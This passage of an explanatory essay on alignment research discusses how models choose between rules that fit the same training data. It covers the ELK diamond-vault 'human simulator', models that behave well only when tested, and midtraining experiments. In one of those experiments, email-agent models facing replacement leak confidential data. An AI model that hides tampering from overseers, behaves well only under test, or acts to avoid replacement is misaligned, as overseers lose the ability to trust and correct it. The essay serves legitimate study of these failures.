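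### Which remedy to try

Whatever remedy the team uses, it should keep some divergence cases out of training and construct them differently from the ones it trains on. BERT learned a false rule about passives from the examples that McCoy and colleagues added to its training data, and testing it on more cases from the same templates would not have exposed that rule.

| What the team has | What to try | What to watch for |
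|---|---|---|
| A small, balanced set of labelled divergence cases and controls | Retrain the last layer. If that fails, use features from earlier layers or add the cases to the full training set | The network may have discarded the intended feature, or may memorise the new cases |
| Group labels for the whole training set | Train on a balanced subset, then try group DRO with strong regularisation | The reweighted data may make another shortcut more predictive |
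| Group labels for a validation set only | Retrain the last layer on part of that set, or use Just Train Twice | Wrong labels among the early model's mistakes |
| Unlabelled data from where people will use the model, and a budget for a few labels | Label the examples about which a pretrained model is least confident, or use DivDis to find disputed ones | The data may contain no divergence cases, or the model may be confidently wrong about them |
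| Only a description of the unwanted trait | Use inoculation prompting if a prompt can bring out the trait, and an inoculation adapter if not | Prompts that resemble the instruction may bring the trait back, and the wanted trait may weaken |

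## Choosing between rules when no labelled divergence case is available

Nearly all the methods so far need someone who can show the model a divergence case and knows the right answer. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, because the input is too hard for any person to judge. At other times people know what the model should do, but they can't put the model in that situation before they start relying on it.

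### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of missing answers with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could lead to just as good a video as one that stops a thief.

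To predict the video after a theft with tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it "knows" about the theft. The researchers therefore imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple scenarios in which they can see what happened. Two rules fit those examples:

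- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that. This is the intended rule.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that as the answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
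| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the only divergence case, and the person's label matches the wrong rule. The same is true of every divergence case, because the two rules differ only where a person would be mistaken. More human labels on these cases would therefore train the model to follow the human simulator.

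Even a few such cases in the training set do harm. If people mislabel 2% of the training questions because of tampering they can't see, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 98%. These mistakes all favour the human simulator, whereas random labelling mistakes only make it harder to tell two rules apart by their scores.

If the labels contain no mistakes, the human simulator and the intended rule have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. They propose a remedy and then look for any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Such a counterexample shows that the remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

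### Asking someone who knows more

One possible remedy is to get labels from a person with better information. For example, a trusted operator could run the vault and try to fool the people watching it on video. She knows what she did, so she can label videos that would mislead everyone else.

Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets this training example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

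The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would catch everything the operator could think of, so it would fit her labels as well as the direct translator. But it would miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands, such as an obscure way to corrupt a computer's memory through its transistors. The operator's labels therefore rule out one coincident rule but not a better-informed version of it.

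Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach the operator as much as they can. The same difficulty returns with a reporter that imitates a person who has learned everything the assistants can teach within a reasonable budget. Better labels still help, since each improvement enlarges the set of attacks that the reporter would reveal, but they won't make it reveal attacks that the people writing the labels can't detect.

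The researchers also tried to find an inductive bias that would favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. A direct translator needs only a conversion for each concept in the questions, so a penalty on complexity might favour it. But the conversions can get longer as the predictor gets larger. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, a rule for counting the people in it may be very long, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Once the conversions became more complex than that model, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

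Christiano and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no labels for the hard cases, which is to compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. If the reporter mentions only the obvious tampering, it may be imitating a person. They conclude that penalties of these kinds narrow the conditions under which training produces the wrong rule, but do not solve the problem in the worst case.

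### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

People can test how real models generalise beyond easy labels by using hard questions that do have reliable answers, and leaving those answers out of training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic problems. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training examples a model could get from easy ones:

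(E − U) / (H − U).

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. E is the accuracy after training on easy examples, H after training on hard examples, and U with no examples. If a model scored 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would provide 80% of the benefit of the hard ones.

For Llama-2-70b with eight or ten examples in the prompt, the figure was between 70% and 100% on all the human measures of difficulty, including school grade and number of reasoning steps. It fell when the gap in difficulty was very large. On university science questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples provided 57%.

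Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones. In one comparison, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a classifier trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than one trained on hard questions.

This result is encouraging because it excludes a model that had learned to answer as a third-grader would, mistakes included, which would have failed the university questions. But it does not exclude the human simulator, since a model that had learned to answer as an expert would have passed. "Say what is true" and "say what an expert would believe" have a divergence rate of zero on any test that experts can mark. Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can answer reliably. They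 also could not rule out that the models had seen some test questions during pretraining.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that good results on unfamiliar questions can come from a coincident rule. They studied reward models, which compare two responses and predict which one follows an instruction better. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on programming instructions chose the better response to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones.

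But the reward models usually preferred the response that was more predictable as text, and good responses often are more predictable. To separate the two rules, the researchers wrote instructions that a person might be tempted to disobey. A simplified example is an instruction to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on these. They seemed to have learned to recognise what a typical person on the internet would write, which is close to the human simulator.

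Clymer and colleagues collected 15 combinations of training and test data into a benchmark. Methods that used the model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still scored near or below chance on six of the 15. The researchers chose these combinations for their difficulty, so that proportion doesn't estimate how often such training fails in general. They propose the benchmark as a stand-in for tasks where people can't check the answers. A method that fails on it probably deserves little trust on harder tasks, but passing is weaker evidence in a method's favour because the test is targeted.

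The models in both studies are several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The questions the studies raise also apply to other models. Experiments from 2026 address a similar question by testing whether training newer models on short conversations, which people can check easily, carries over to long tasks in which the model acts by itself.

### When every staged case is a test

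Even when people know the right answer, they may be unable to stage a case that tests for it. "Behave as intended when tested" is a coincident rule, since it agrees with "behave as intended" on every test. If a model can always tell a test from real use, the divergence rate is zero on any test set people could build, and adding cases will not help. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because test inputs might share a feature, such as invented company names, that training has tied to the good behaviour. A model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use is easier to catch. If it does so on 2% of staged cases and misbehaves on all of those, a set of 100 cases has about an 87% chance of including at least one failure. But nobody knows that rate in advance, so a clean result puts no firm limit on what the model will do in real use. Real use will eventually supply divergence cases, but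 by then people will already be relying on the model's answers.

### Documents that come before the examples

If developers can't supply data that separates two rules, they can try to change which one the model tends to learn. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. It trains the model on many synthetic documents that discuss its *model spec* and the reasons behind it. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave.

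They first tried this on a deliberately ambiguous dataset, in which a chat assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they value affordable things, because they like American things, or simply because they like those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on the cheese dataset.

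The first copy later preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. The cheese data contained no divergence case for the two values, so the difference must have come from the documents.

A second experiment used a more serious test, in which the model works as an email agent for a company, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no chances to avoid being replaced. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action.

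| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning came close to these final rates by itself, except with Qwen3. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on enough examples with written reasoning, its rate approached zero with or without midtraining. Midtraining mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about ten.

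The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many narrower ones. The rate at which Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with the narrower rules, and 2% with the explanations. A rule stated without its purpose is ambiguous, and explaining the purpose can exclude some of its possible meanings.

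The email test differs greatly from the fine-tuning conversations but not from the documents, which discussed the motives the test is meant to provoke. The result is good evidence that a model can act on a principle it learned from text, but weaker evidence about how it would act in situations that the writers of a spec did not foresee.

### Charter or Coin

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such a preference survives other training. It used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. Under the *Coin* rule, the dispatcher chooses the cheapest crew. Under the *Charter* rule, which doesn't mention cost, it first excludes crews that lack the skill or specialty for the voyage, or that have already made three voyages that week. It then chooses the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, with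 further rules for ties.

One of their training examples shows how the two rules can coincide. The voyage has difficulty 4 and needs three sailors for five days. The table lists the two cheapest of the five crews.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fees | Daily rate per sailor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 285 | 15 | 510 |

Kest is the cheapest crew and also the only one of the five with enough skill, so both rules select Kest. Adding 200 coins to Kest's fees would make this a divergence case. Kest's total would rise to 605, so the Coin rule would select Uvara and the Charter would still select Kest.

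The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of midtraining text. One copy's text included documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, another's included documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy's text included neither. They then gave each copy some general instruction training and fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, the two rules agreed on all of them. In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 assignments, or 2%, with divergence cases labelled by one of the rules.

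They then tested every copy on new divergence cases. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the Charter, then the share that followed Coin. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents in midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90%, 7% | 13%, 82% | 92%, 5% |
| Neither | 37%, 55% | 5%, 92% | 77%, 9% |
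| Coin | 5%, 92% | 0%, 62% | 38%, 46% |

With ambiguous examples, the documents determined the outcome, as they did in the cheese experiment. But 164 examples favouring Coin reduced the rate at which the Charter model chose Charter from 90% to 13%. The control model chose Charter 5% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the advantage from the Charter documents shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. With the midtraining text increased to a billion tokens, the Charter model still chose Charter only 17% of the time.

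Baines and colleagues write that the preference reverses in either direction, but their results support this only for the Charter model. After 164 examples against that choice, the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew.

The model is harder to sway than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both rules and all 164 that distinguished them favoured Coin. A learner that followed its documents against such evidence would be hard to correct. Warstadt and colleagues also found that a few exceptions could change which rule a pretrained model used, and in their case the change was desirable. A fairer test of the documents is a mixture in which 10% of the examples favour the Charter, 10% favour Coin and the rest are ambiguous. The examples then give no overall reason to prefer either rule, so the documents could have decided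 between them. Baines and colleagues report that this mixture also removed most of the effect of midtraining.

The conflicting examples also made the Charter model sensitive to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, it kept choosing the Charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 Coin examples, its Charter choices fell sharply as the price difference grew, which suggests a mixture of the two rules.

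The researchers quizzed both versions of the Charter model on the Charter's clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and gave them everyday choices between following a rule and saving money. One version chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the other 13%, yet their answers to these questions were nearly the same. Asking a model which rule it follows is therefore a poor substitute for a divergence case, even when the model can state the intended rule perfectly.

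### Clauses that no example demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate every rule in a long spec, so they might hope midtraining will teach the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on assignments that all followed the Charter, but in which only five of its seven clauses ever affected the choice. The other two, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaking rules, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

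Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. On cases that depended on the other two, the documents raised accuracy from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model. The effect is real, particularly for the larger model, but even GLM-4.5-Air had not learned the Charter, since it still broke a rule in nearly half of the relevant cases.

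Much of the benefit seems to come from worked examples inside the documents. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B and ambiguous fine-tuning, the usual documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that described the Charter without working through any cases raised them only to 37%. This matters for the original problem because people can't write correct worked examples for cases they can't judge.

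A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers made up a language called Python 4, described eight of its unusual rules in midtraining documents, and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Use of the other four rules, such as writing AND in capitals, fell during fine-tuning. When the amount of midtraining grew with model size, the three models' use of these undemonstrated rules fell from 48–75% to 9–50%.

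Baines and colleagues found the fall surprising. The fine-tuning examples may have taught the model not to use the rules missing from them. The researchers had chosen programs that did not use those rules, so "write ordinary Python apart from these four changes" fitted every example.

### The same examples with a different training method

The models so far had learned by copying correct assignments. In reinforcement learning, the model instead gets rewards for its own answers, and on ambiguous assignments it gets the same reward for following either rule.

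With ordinary fine-tuning, Charter documents raised Gemma 4 26B's share of Charter choices by 20 or 34 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew with or without the documents. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen successful answers a model already gives, and these models chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the Charter's crew before this stage. That may be why they mostly chose the cheapest crew afterwards, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

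When the model wrote out its reasoning, the documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. The model often quoted the Charter, sometimes word for word, while narrowing down the crews, but then chose the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to recall some of the rules or had recalled them without applying them.

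According to Baines and colleagues, a 2026 Anthropic study found that the effects of similar documents can persist through reinforcement learning, while an OpenAI study found that they tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

### Repeating the cheese and email experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' experiments. For the cheese data, they asked how much of the change came from the combination of documents and fine-tuning. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. If T is the rate of pro-American answers, the effect of the combination is

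T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose the rate is 40% with neither kind of training, 42% with the cheese training alone, 55% with the document training alone, and 60% with both. Together, the two kinds of training raise the rate by 20 points. The document training alone would raise it by 15 points and the cheese training alone by 2, so only 3 points come from combining them.

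They calculated this for both values in six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the effect was 16 points for pro-American values and slightly negative for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, whereas Li and colleagues used four, so individual figures may be inaccurate. The results suggest that the documents often influence a model's values directly and only sometimes change what it learns from an ambiguous example. This difference may not matter to a developer who only wants the model to have the values, but it matters to anyone who hopes to use documents to determine how a model interprets its training data.

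The email results held up better. A new run with Qwen2.5 produced harmful actions in 6% of tests with midtraining and 44% without, close to the original figures. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with responses that conflicted with the spec raised the rates to 31% with midtraining and 65% without. With 20% conflicting examples, the midtrained model's rate was 67%, about what it had been before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples conflicted.

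The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Documents can influence which rule a model learns when the examples fit both, and in the email test they still helped when some of the examples were bad. They help much less once the examples contain even a little consistent evidence for the rival rule. This is a particular problem for the vault, where each mistake that people make because of hidden tampering is a labelled divergence case in favour of the human simulator, and nobody can find and remove those mistakes. Nobody has run the Charter experiment on that pair of rules, so we don't know whether 2% of such mistakes would be enough to outweigh the documents.

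Most of the Charter results come from one trained model per condition and one fairly simple task. Baines and colleagues built their method from public descriptions, and they expect that the leading developers have more effective, undisclosed methods. The stress test is therefore evidence about the publicly described method. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' own versions would withstand the same 164 examples until the companies publish such a test or let someone else run it.
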